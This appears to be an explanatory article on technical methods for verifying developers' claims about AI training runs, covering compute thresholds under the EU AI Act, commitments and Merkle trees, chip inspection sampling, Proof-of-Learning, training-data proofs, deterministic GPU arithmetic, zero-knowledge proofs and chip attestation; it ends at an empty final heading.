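# Learning cryptography and machine-learning security to verify claims about AI training

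## What a verifier needs to find out about a training run

Training verification uses technical methods to check what a developer says about how it made an AI model. It borrows from cryptography, machine-learning security and chip design, and its founding papers date from 2021 and 2023. It checks the training run, the weeks or months during which hundreds or thousands of specialised chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's weights. These weights are the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. In the literature, the *prover* is the party that trained the model and makes a claim about how it did so. The *verifier*, which may be a regulator, an auditor or another government, checks the claim.

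One such claim, how much computation a training run used, already has legal force. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Legislators kept this threshold when they amended the Act in 2026, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows. A developer whose model crosses the threshold, or is going to, must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

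The developer calculates the number in that notification from its own records. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow two methods. The developer can multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. Or it can count the arithmetic operations, usually by multiplying six by the number of weights and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. With the second method, a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes out at 7.5×10^22 FLOP. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9×10^24 FLOP for a run that exceeded the notification threshold.

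Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and to fine a company just for refusing an information request, as the journalist Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers give the regulator documents and access to the model, but they don't produce a count of operations, because a finished set of weights contains no record of how much computation went into it. Outsiders can only estimate the number. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, infers training computation from benchmark scores.

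### The claims worth checking

The amount of computation is the easiest property of a run to write into law, but a verifier may care more about others. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), one of the founding papers, adds the training data (such as whether a text collection contains code for exploiting security holes), the settings (such as what share of the steps used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward) and the model's scores on agreed tests. A rule can combine these properties, for example by capping the test score of any model trained with more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on code.

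A verifier also needs to check whether the prover trained anything else. A company can document one run perfectly and not disclose a second. Much of Shavit's design addresses this possibility.

To back up its claims, a prover keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the data in the order it was used, the settings, the code, and a series of *checkpoints* (copies of the weights saved during training). Because a transcript contains almost everything needed to reproduce the model, no company will readily give it to an inspector. A verifier therefore first needs a way to hold the prover to one fixed transcript without seeing it.

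### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 32 bytes however large the file is. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. If a prover publishes the hash of a checkpoint today, it cannot produce a different checkpoint next year and pass it off as the original. A published value that fixes data in this way is a *commitment*. If an outsider could guess the data, the prover mixes in a secret random number before hashing so that the outsider can't confirm a guess by hashing it and comparing the results.

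A large run has perhaps millions of batches of data, and the verifier wants to look at only a few. With one hash over the whole collection, the prover would have to reveal every batch to prove anything about one of them. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. With eight batches, for example, the prover hashes each one to get h1 to h8, hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value remains, called the root. The prover publishes only the root.

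```
                    root
            /                  \
        h1234                  h5678
       /     \                /     \
     h12     h34            h56     h78
    /  \    /  \           /  \    /  \
   h1  h2  h3  h4         h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Suppose the verifier later asks for batch 3. The prover hands over the batch and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier hashes the batch to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678 to get a root. If this root matches the published one, the batch is the one the prover committed to in third place. The other seven batches stay hidden. Each doubling of the collection adds one hash to the prover's answer, so 20 hashes are enough for a million batches.

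But a prover can just as easily commit to a false record. The commitment shows only that the record has not changed since the prover committed to it. To check that the record matches what happened in the data centre, the verifier needs evidence from the chips.

### Shavit's design

Shavit assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", cryptography's term for a party that is willing to break the rule, but only if it can still appear to comply. A company that could lose its reputation and licence fits this description, as does a government that wants to stay in a treaty. This assumption makes the verifier's job much easier, because inspections only need to make cheating likely to be detected. A prover that refuses inspection also exposes itself, much as a company does when it locks out its financial auditors.

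A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice of the weights. In this design, each chip's firmware, its built-in software, briefly pauses training at random moments, copies the slice to storage that the prover keeps, and records a hash of it. The timing must be random because a prover that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The firmware either stores the hash in memory that only it can write to or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. Attestation, a signed statement by the chip about which software it is running, helps confirm that the logging firmware is in place.

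The same chips also run climate models and other work unrelated to AI, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish this from AI work. Some chips would have to stay exempt, which leaves a large gap, since the guarantee covers only the chips the prover lets the verifier monitor. Shavit proposes that the verifier use whatever political leverage it has to bring more chips under monitoring over time.

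Shavit concedes that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections by physically tampering with it. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the packaging shows signs of opening. Inspectors therefore examine a random sample of chips by hand, in the data centre or at a neutral site. They match the serial number, read the logged hashes and look for damage. Inspection is less effective against a back door that someone built in before the chip left the factory, a threat Shavit treats as mostly beyond the paper's scope.

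At the data centre, the prover must explain every hash that the inspectors find. For each one, it supplies a training transcript that leads to weights containing the hashed slice. The verifier at first receives only hashes of the transcript. It later gets access to the contents inside an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, where it re-runs selected stretches of training and compares the results. The prover must supply transcripts for small runs too, because the verifier cannot tell from a single slice whether the model was large or small. This requires a lot of storage, as one checkpoint may take up terabytes.

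All this fails if the prover owns chips the verifier doesn't know about, so the design also tracks chips through the supply chain. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with small enough features. An international body would monitor those plants, hold each handler responsible for chips until the next handler takes them, and keep a directory of final owners from which inspectors would draw their sample.

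The directory would be incomplete from the start. By 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the design needs, though Shavit expected these to matter less as newer chips outpaced them. The number of chips without a clear owner has since become large. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power). Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would identify much of the rest and leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. A million H100s running together at full speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in under three hours.

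A hidden site is a practical worry at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s can reach in twelve days at full speed or a little over three weeks at half speed. Koopmanschap and Barten found that cooling towers make most facilities above about 10,000 H100-equivalents identifiable in satellite images, provided nobody is trying to hide them. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's.

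### How many chips to inspect

For the chips that are in the directory, Shavit gives a formula for the size of the sample:

s ≥ [ln(1−p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · Tm/T

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| s | chips to inspect in each monitoring period | to be found |
| p | desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | size of the run, in FLOP | 9.9×10^24 |
| a | FLOP one chip can perform in a day | 8.64×10^19 (one H100) |
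| T | length of the run, in days | 365 |
| C | chips in the stock | 100,000 |
| f | average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |

A run of size H that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a chip drawn at random belongs to the run with probability H/(aTC). Snapshots are logged at random times, so the chance that a chip has logged at least one in a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f·Tm). The product of these two probabilities, q, is the chance that one inspection finds evidence of the run. Over the whole run the verifier makes s·T/Tm inspections, and all of them miss with probability (1−q)^(s·T/Tm). Requiring this probability to be at most 1−p and taking logarithms gives the formula.

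The example is a row from Shavit's table, for a scaled-up version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model with 280 billion weights. H/a is 114,583 H100-days, or about 1.15×10^5. That equals 314 of the 100,000 chips running for a year. A chip logs an average of three snapshots in 30 days, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−3), about 0.95, and each inspection has a 0.298% chance of finding evidence. Dividing ln(0.1) by ln(1 − 0.00298) gives about 771 inspections a year, enough to cover fewer than 1% of the chips. Multiplying by 30/365 gives 63.4, which rounds up to 64 inspections every 30 days.

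When the run occupies a small part of the stock, T nearly cancels out. With these values of p, f and Tm, the yearly number of inspections is close to 884 × C ÷ (H/a). Ten times as many chips need ten times as many inspections, and a run ten times as large needs a tenth as many. Because T has so little effect, a prover gains little by stretching a run over more time on fewer chips. Shavit found that even a hundredfold stretch cuts the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips to finish sooner doesn't help either, because the number of chip-days, and so of snapshots, stays the same while more chips carry evidence. This matters because big sites can now finish runs quickly. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

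Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. If C is the current figure of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, catching a run of that size anywhere in the world would take about 3,090 inspections a year, or 254 every 30 days. Catching one at the EU threshold would take about 154,000 a year. The conversion into H100s is rough because Epoch AI bases it on the chips' maximum 8-bit speed, while Shavit's figure for the H100 is for 16-bit speed.

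| Run to catch | FLOP | Chip stock | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14×10^23 | 100,000 | 24,300 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion weights | 9.9×10^24 | 100,000 | 771 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion weights | 9.9×10^24 | 10 million | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion weights | 1.27×10^26 | 10 million | 6,020 |
| EU threshold, 2026 stock | 10^25 | 20.2 million | 154,000 |
| Grok 4, 2026 stock | 5×10^26 | 20.2 million | 3,090 |
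| Grok 4, one large developer | 5×10^26 | 2 million | 305 |

The first four rows are Shavit's, and the others apply the same formula to the newer figures. The last row is for a verifier checking a single prover. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about two million of around 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so inspectors would often have to visit the chips' owners instead. The worldwide rows matter because several provers could each contribute a few chips to a joint run. Shavit's remedy is to treat them all as one large prover.

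Shavit also estimated how many inspectors would be needed. Assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The same rate applied to the 2026 chip stock gives about 154 inspectors. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff shortly before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Its job is to test models, so a chip inspectorate would be a new institution.

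The smaller a training run, the more chips a verifier has to inspect to catch it. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's among ten million H100s would take 2.43 million inspections a year, and the scheme doesn't cover training on consumer graphics cards. Snapshots from the first H FLOP, where H is the threshold, don't prove a violation because the prover might have stopped there. The stated probability of detection therefore holds only for runs of at least 2H. To extend it to runs between H and 2H, the verifier has to halve H and inspect twice as many chips. The largest runs become easier to catch as they grow, but a fixed threshold such as the EU's becomes harder to police as the stock of chips grows.

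### True and false transcripts

Suppose all of this works, and an inspector obtains the hash of a slice of weights from a forbidden run. The prover then has to explain the slice, and it can lie. It might claim that the slice came from the random starting weights of a model it had not begun to train. It might split one long run into a dozen short ones, each starting where the last left off, so that none crosses the threshold. Or it might invent a training history, with harmless data and plausible checkpoints, that ends at exactly the right weights.

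Re-running the entire transcript would take as much computation as the original training, and would still not establish whether the transcript is true, because small hardware differences make even honest repetitions diverge. Shavit turns instead to Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method for showing that a party did the computation behind a model, which re-runs only selected segments. It was designed to expose a thief who has the finished model but no record of its training. Shavit's prover is harder to catch because it has the true transcript, can alter it wherever that helps, and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run.

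A verifier can rule out some of the cruder lies. If every run must start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, the prover can no longer pass off a half-trained model as a fresh start. If the prover must commit to its data and settings before training begins, it cannot tailor a false history to fit the weights the chips log, because it does not yet know what those weights will be. This second remedy is hard to apply to reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data during the run, because that data does not exist at the start. For the general case, Shavit had no procedure that was both efficient and provably hard to fool, and left finding one as an open problem.

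## Checking a training transcript by re-running parts of it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes the method that Shavit used. The method can expose someone who has stolen a model, because repeating training is easier than reversing it.

Training consists of many small steps. In each step, the chips process one batch of data, calculate the gradient (how the model's error on that batch would change if each weight changed slightly) and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Anyone who has the weights before a step, the batch and the settings can repeat the step and see what weights it produces. Recovering the earlier weights from the later ones is harder. Jia and colleagues argue that this takes at least as much computation as the step itself, since even testing a guess at the earlier weights requires a gradient calculation.

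### The Proof-of-Learning procedure

During training, the prover records which items were in each batch, a hash of those items, and the settings. Every k steps it also saves a checkpoint. When training ends, it encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes the signature, so nobody else can copy the record and claim to have had it first. The prover can withhold the data until the verifier asks for it, because the hashes prevent it from swapping in other data later.

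The verifier then works through the record:

1. It tests whether the starting weights look random. Developers usually draw them from a known distribution, and a statistical test compares each layer of the model with that distribution. In a small image classifier, at least one layer failed this test after an average of seven training steps. A prover that started from an existing model must supply a valid record for that model too.
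2. It measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next. In each epoch (one pass through the data), it picks out the Q largest moves.
3. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint, checks the data against the hashes and repeats the k steps.
4. It compares the result with the later checkpoint. If the distance between them exceeds a set tolerance, it rejects the whole record.

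The verifier re-runs the parts of the transcript where the weights change most, because honest training changes them in small steps. A forger who wants to get from random weights to stolen weights with little compute probably has to make a large change somewhere.

To find out how much tolerance an honest prover needs, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then repeated the training from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. They scaled the error so that 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating single steps gave an error of 0.001, but repeating the whole run gave 0.955. An honest repetition of the whole run ends up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model does, so the verifier has to check short stretches.

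### Why identical runs drift apart

Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In an example from *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in that order as 32-bit numbers and then rounding to 16 bits gives 23.390625. If 10.02 and 0.2 are added first, the result is 23.375 instead.

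A GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training, divides a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and may add their results in whatever order they finish. Different types of GPU also divide the work differently. Both affect how the sum is rounded. The discrepancies are tiny, but each training step builds on the weights from the previous one, so over tens of thousands of steps they grow and produce a different model.

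Software can force a fixed order. When Jia and colleagues tried this in 2021, the whole-run error for ResNet-20 fell only to 0.569, accuracy dropped by more than a percentage point, and training became much slower. For the larger ResNet-50, the error didn't fall at all. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but not across types. To fix this, they calculated with 64-bit numbers and rounded to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most discrepancies. Occasionally two GPUs' results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer logs which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. This gave identical weights on three types of GPU, for models of up to 117 million weights, but training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

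By 2026 exact repetition on identical hardware had become much cheaper. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured the cost of bit-exact determinism, which means that repeating a step gives exactly the same numbers. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s:

| Length of each training text, in tokens | Extra time per step |
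|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 8.2% |

Nearly all of the extra time goes into attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others, so the slowdown is greater for longer texts. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic attention reduces speed by up to 37.9%, and its better scheduling makes the slowest part, the gradient calculation, up to 1.28 times as fast.

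The 8.2% figure may be too low for the largest models. Developers often split each matrix multiplication across several chips, which must add up their partial results at every layer. For large transfers, the available deterministic settings cut the speed of this exchange by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom code could avoid most of the loss, but they have not built it. At least one leading developer seems to have solved the problem for its own systems. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4's training software as deterministic from end to end. *CertiSum* (2026) reports training that gives identical results on different hardware platforms and with the work divided among the chips in different ways, which could help a verifier whose chips differ from the prover's.

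If re-running a step reproduces the original result exactly, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero, so a forger can't pass off a discrepancy as normal variation. The verifier can also compare a 32-byte hash for each step, so the prover needs full checkpoints only as starting points for re-runs.

### Storage against re-running

Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all. The number of checkpoints is 78,000/k, and the verifier re-runs a share Qk/390 of the training. With Q = 1:

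| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints stored | Steps re-run | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 200 | 78,000 | 100% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 7,800 | 10% |
| 13 | 6,000 | 2,600 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 78,000 | 200 | 0.26% |

Many developers already save a checkpoint every epoch, and Jia and colleagues found that re-running one epoch at a time keeps the error well below 1. But each epoch then contains only one stretch to choose from, so the verifier has to repeat the entire run. Cutting the verifier's work to a tenth requires the prover to store ten times as many checkpoints. The extra storage is trivial for ResNet-20, but not for a model with 405 billion weights, the size of the largest Llama 3.1. One copy of those weights takes 810 gigabytes, and 2,000 copies would take 1.6 petabytes.

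A verifier who re-runs a tenth of the steps in a 200-epoch training run sees practically the whole dataset. Each epoch uses a new shuffle of the pictures, so the chance that a given picture never appears in the re-run steps is 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion. If a language model were trained on its data only once, the verifier would see about 10% of it.

Researchers have since found false records that pass the original checks and cost less to produce than the training itself.

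### Proving which data the prover used

Proof-of-Learning only has to make forgery take more compute than honest training, because a thief then gains little by forging. A company that wants to hide what it trained on may be willing to use the extra compute. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore set a stricter goal, Proof-of-Training-Data, which must hold against any computationally feasible forgery, even one that takes more compute than the original run. The prover must be unable to find a second dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training, and the verifier must be able to recognise checkpoints that the declared data did not produce.

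To rule out a second dataset, the protocol leaves the prover almost no choice over how training starts. The prover hashes every item of data, joins the hashes and a 32-bit number of its choosing, and hashes the result to get a random seed. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. If the prover changes a single character in the dataset, it gets different starting weights and a different order. This combines Shavit's ideas of a seeded start and data fixed in advance. The prover can't choose starting weights close to the ones it wants to reach, or craft a batch that pushes the weights in a chosen direction.

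Choi and colleagues give only an informal argument that this is hard to get around. In a linear model, every starting point leads to roughly the same final weights, so the seed offers no protection. A deep network has an enormous number of equivalent sets of final weights, because reordering its internal units doesn't change what it does. If these sets lie far apart, a random starting point is very unlikely to lead to a particular one. Choi and colleagues don't establish when they are far enough apart.

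The seed is useful only if the prover really trained on the data in that order. To check this, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model does unusually well on data it has just seen. They define a memorisation score for each piece of text:

M(d, W) = average loss on validation data − loss on d

Here d is the text, W is a checkpoint, and loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. The validation data comes from the same source, but the prover leaves it out of training. Suppose the average validation loss stays at 3.20 while the loss on a passage falls from 3.18 to 3.05 over one segment of training. The passage's score then rises by 0.13, from 0.02 to 0.15. One would expect a jump like this if the segment included the passage, and little change if it didn't.

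### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiment on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. On average, the score for a segment's data peaked at the checkpoint right after that segment and then fell. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the order of the training data. The pattern was clearer in the Pythia model with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million. It seems to weaken towards the end of training, when the updates to the weights get smaller.

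To check the order, the verifier counts how many texts from a segment show a bigger jump than the median text in the whole dataset. If the declared order is false, each text has a 50% chance of exceeding that median. A count of 60 out of 100 would then occur by luck about 3% of the time, and 600 out of 1,000 less than once in a billion. A small sample is therefore enough, and most of the experiments used 1% of the data.

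Choi and colleagues then tried four kinds of false record.

In a **glued run**, the prover joins the start of one run to the end of another to hide the data used early in the second run. The weights move abnormally far at the join, and the checkpoints after it show no trace of the data from before it.

**Invented checkpoints.** To avoid the abnormal move, the prover fills the gap with weighted averages of the checkpoints on either side. Well-chosen averages make the validation loss look normal, but these checkpoints fail the memorisation test because the prover never trained them on the segments they supposedly follow.

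**Skipped data.** The prover claims to have used more data than it did. The verifier looks at the smallest jumps. Suppose 10% of validation texts have jumps below some low value. If 2% of a segment's texts have jumps below that value, the prover can have skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of the segment. This upper limit was tight enough to distinguish honest segments from ones in which the prover had skipped as little as 5%. A high limit doesn't prove that the prover skipped anything, so the verifier re-runs the segment to check.

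A prover can train on extra data without disclosing it. The memorisation test can't detect this, because the verifier doesn't have the extra texts to test. Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text, or 5% computer code, to a single segment. In both cases the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, and re-running the segment gave a different result.

Added data is probably the most important case for a regulator, and detecting it depends the most on re-running. A prover can hide the signs of secret data by skipping some declared data to make room for it. It can also add a little to every segment so that none stands out. The verifier therefore re-runs some randomly chosen segments as well as the suspicious ones.

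How well this works depends on how many segments the prover altered. If the verifier re-runs 3 of the 18 and the prover altered nine, the chance of hitting at least one is 1 − (9/18 × 8/17 × 7/16), or 90%. If the prover altered only one, the chance is 3/18, or 17%, and the verifier would have to re-run 17 segments to raise it to at least 90%. More frequent checkpoints reduce the computation needed to detect widespread cheating. With 1,800 segments, half of them altered, three re-runs would still have an 88% chance of hitting at least one while repeating only 0.17% of the original computation. If only one segment were altered, the chance of finding it would fall to 0.17%.

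Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% of the compute used in the original training. The verifier calculates losses four times, each time on 1% of the data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step. This estimate excludes re-running segments of the training. Re-running three of 18 segments would add 16.7%, for a total of 18%.

They acknowledge that their method can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so it can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden back doors. It also can't handle reinforcement learning, which was already a problem for Shavit's idea of fixing the data in advance. This is a bigger gap now than it was in 2023, since developers rely much more on reinforcement learning. The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the prover's data, weights and code. *Mechanisms to Verify International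 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing the re-running in a data centre that both sides trust, where it could check practically every property of a run.

### Tests on larger models

The memorisation effect also appears in models much larger than GPT-2. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues tested whether how well a model predicted a text was linked to when that text came up in training. They studied more than 40 models that other developers had made by further training Pythia and OLMo, another open family. The original models had 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the link was so strong that chance would produce it at most about once in 100 million tries. The researchers wanted to identify copies of a model, so they didn't test whether a dishonest trainer could fake the pattern.

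Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) did test dishonest trainers in *OVIG*, and found that an attacker who knows the rules can get past both the 2021 and the 2023 methods in at least one setting. Their own audit re-runs random stretches of training and compares gradients instead of weights. They measure how much honest gradients differ between GPUs, then reject anything outside that range. None of the attacks they tried against it succeeded, even with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, and the audit added 14.3% to the computation for Qwen3, an open language model. But they designed it for a customer who chooses the data, publishes the instructions in advance and hires a contractor to adapt a model. A regulator faces a prover that chooses its own data and may have reasons to misreport it.

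In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) deal with undeclared data more directly by recording a fingerprint of the weights after every step, so that the prover can't slip in extra training between two checkpoints. To make the fingerprint, the software multiplies the weights by a fixed random matrix to get a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes the result. Changing only a few weights will almost certainly alter the fingerprint, so a prover who wants to keep it intact has to change many, which is easier to catch when the verifier re-runs random steps. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long. The practical version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the prover's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the prover can't forge or alter what it does. That may be reasonable for academic researchers who want others to trust their results,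 but it is a lot to assume of a government or a large AI company with a strong reason to cheat.

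## Checking a run while the model and data stay secret

Re-running any part of a training run requires the weights, data and code, which companies won't give to inspectors and governments won't give to rivals.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification that could work while the model and data stay secret. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies need little preparation, but a state could defeat them by confining a violation to a few loyal people. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, recorders on the network cables, and sensors that measure power use or other physical signals. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get around these until researchers solve a long list of problems. Zero-knowledge proofs are another option, though until recently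 they looked far too slow.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For training, the statement might be that a certain procedure, applied to certain weights and data, produces weights with a certain hash. The prover translates the computation into a long list of equations that all hold only if every operation is correct, then generates a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying them all. The verifier can check this proof without seeing the numbers.

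Generating the proof is the slow part. The fastest system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found takes up to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass (a single calculation of a model's output) for a model with 13 billion weights. A large training run has millions of forward passes, each followed by a gradient calculation that takes even more computation. They cite Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times the original computation. At that rate, one day of training would take almost 1,400 years to prove on the same chips.

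The older systems also prove different arithmetic from what GPUs perform. Their equations use whole numbers, which add up exactly, so the prover first has to convert the model to numbers with a fixed number of decimal places. GPUs round as they go and get slightly different results. This difference may not matter for a single chatbot answer, but a verifier of training wants to know which operations the GPUs performed.

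With exact arithmetic, one can check that a matrix C is the product of A and B without redoing the multiplication, by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. For n × n matrices, this takes about n² operations, while standard multiplication takes about n³. A GPU rounds the two sides differently, so even a correct product fails the test.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the GPU's own arithmetic, but only for random samples:

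1. Before training, the prover publishes a commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of one training step, including the model's architecture. The description stays secret.
2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The prover runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and the prover publishes the hashes.
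4. Recorders on the cables between servers hash the messages that the servers exchange. Without these, all the evidence would come from the prover, which could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.
5. Once part of the record is fixed, the auditor picks a step and an operation at random. The prover repeats the step on its own GPUs, then proves that the results match the published hashes and that a sample of the arithmetic is correct.

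The equations treat each decimal number as three whole numbers (its sign, exponent and digits) and check that the GPU rounded it properly. This takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, so the auditor checks only a sample of 4,605 entries from each array of results. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. If 0.1% are wrong, that chance rises to 1%.

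Checking a limit on computation takes less work. A prover that trains a larger model than it declared will have weights that don't fit its commitment, and extra steps will show up in the count of network messages. If it uses α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the inputs will expose it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a dataset twice the declared size, and 49 give the same chance of catching one that is 10% too large. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

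For broader checks on a $100 million run with a model of 405 billion weights, they give these figures:

| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% of training cost | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Projected for better code than the current version, which adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | under 0.1% | Calculated from a size of 81 terabytes |
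| Generating proofs | about 0.33% | Projected from an assumed proving speed |
| Total | about 2–10% | Projected |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months | Estimated |

Proving is cheap here only because the auditor checks so little. The budget covers full proofs of ten steps out of 100,000, at $14,000 each, and about 10,000 smaller checks. Full proofs of every step would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. Sampling would probably miss a glued run, because only the step at the join is false and the 10,000 checks have about a 10% chance of even landing on it. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that need little computation on every segment to catch such joins. In this design, the prover would have to prove their results too.

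The greatest risk is in the gradient calculation. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' first target is a model with one million weights, and they say they would have to redesign the protocol if they met a fundamental obstacle there. Hardware faults are another problem, because a run of this size would have roughly 100 to 1,000 silent calculation errors, and a prover could disguise tampering as more of these errors.

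The design also leaves out much of current practice, including reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, traffic between chips in the same server, and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. For reinforcement learning, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with maths and coding tasks, where a fixed rule decides the reward. The prover would commit to its random seeds so that the verifier could check the text the model generated during training.

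### Attestation by the chips

A chip that supports attestation has a secret key installed at the factory. When it starts, it checks that its firmware has an approved signature, measures the software it loads, and signs the result with the key. Many of these chips also offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted so that even the chip's owner can't read it. A verifier could load a secret test, a developer could load a secret model, and both would see only the score. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software.

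For training, chips could sign certificates recording which code and data produced which weights. This would give the verifier the most direct view of the computation, and nothing would need to be re-run. But the verifier must trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it, and whoever manages the keys. The prover also has the chips in its own building and can take them apart. If it extracts a key, it can sign false certificates.

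FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that confidential computing typically offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. The chips would also need enclosures that block tampering or at least record it. Such features have a mixed record even against attackers that aren't states. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

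Attestation has to be complete as well as genuine, because a prover could hide a run by deleting its certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips keep a tamper-resistant count of the certificates they issue. They also point out that a prover could disguise weights as other data, which remains difficult to check for.

The problem of trust may be impossible to solve between rival states. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to chips that both sides would trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

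### Recording traffic and re-running samples

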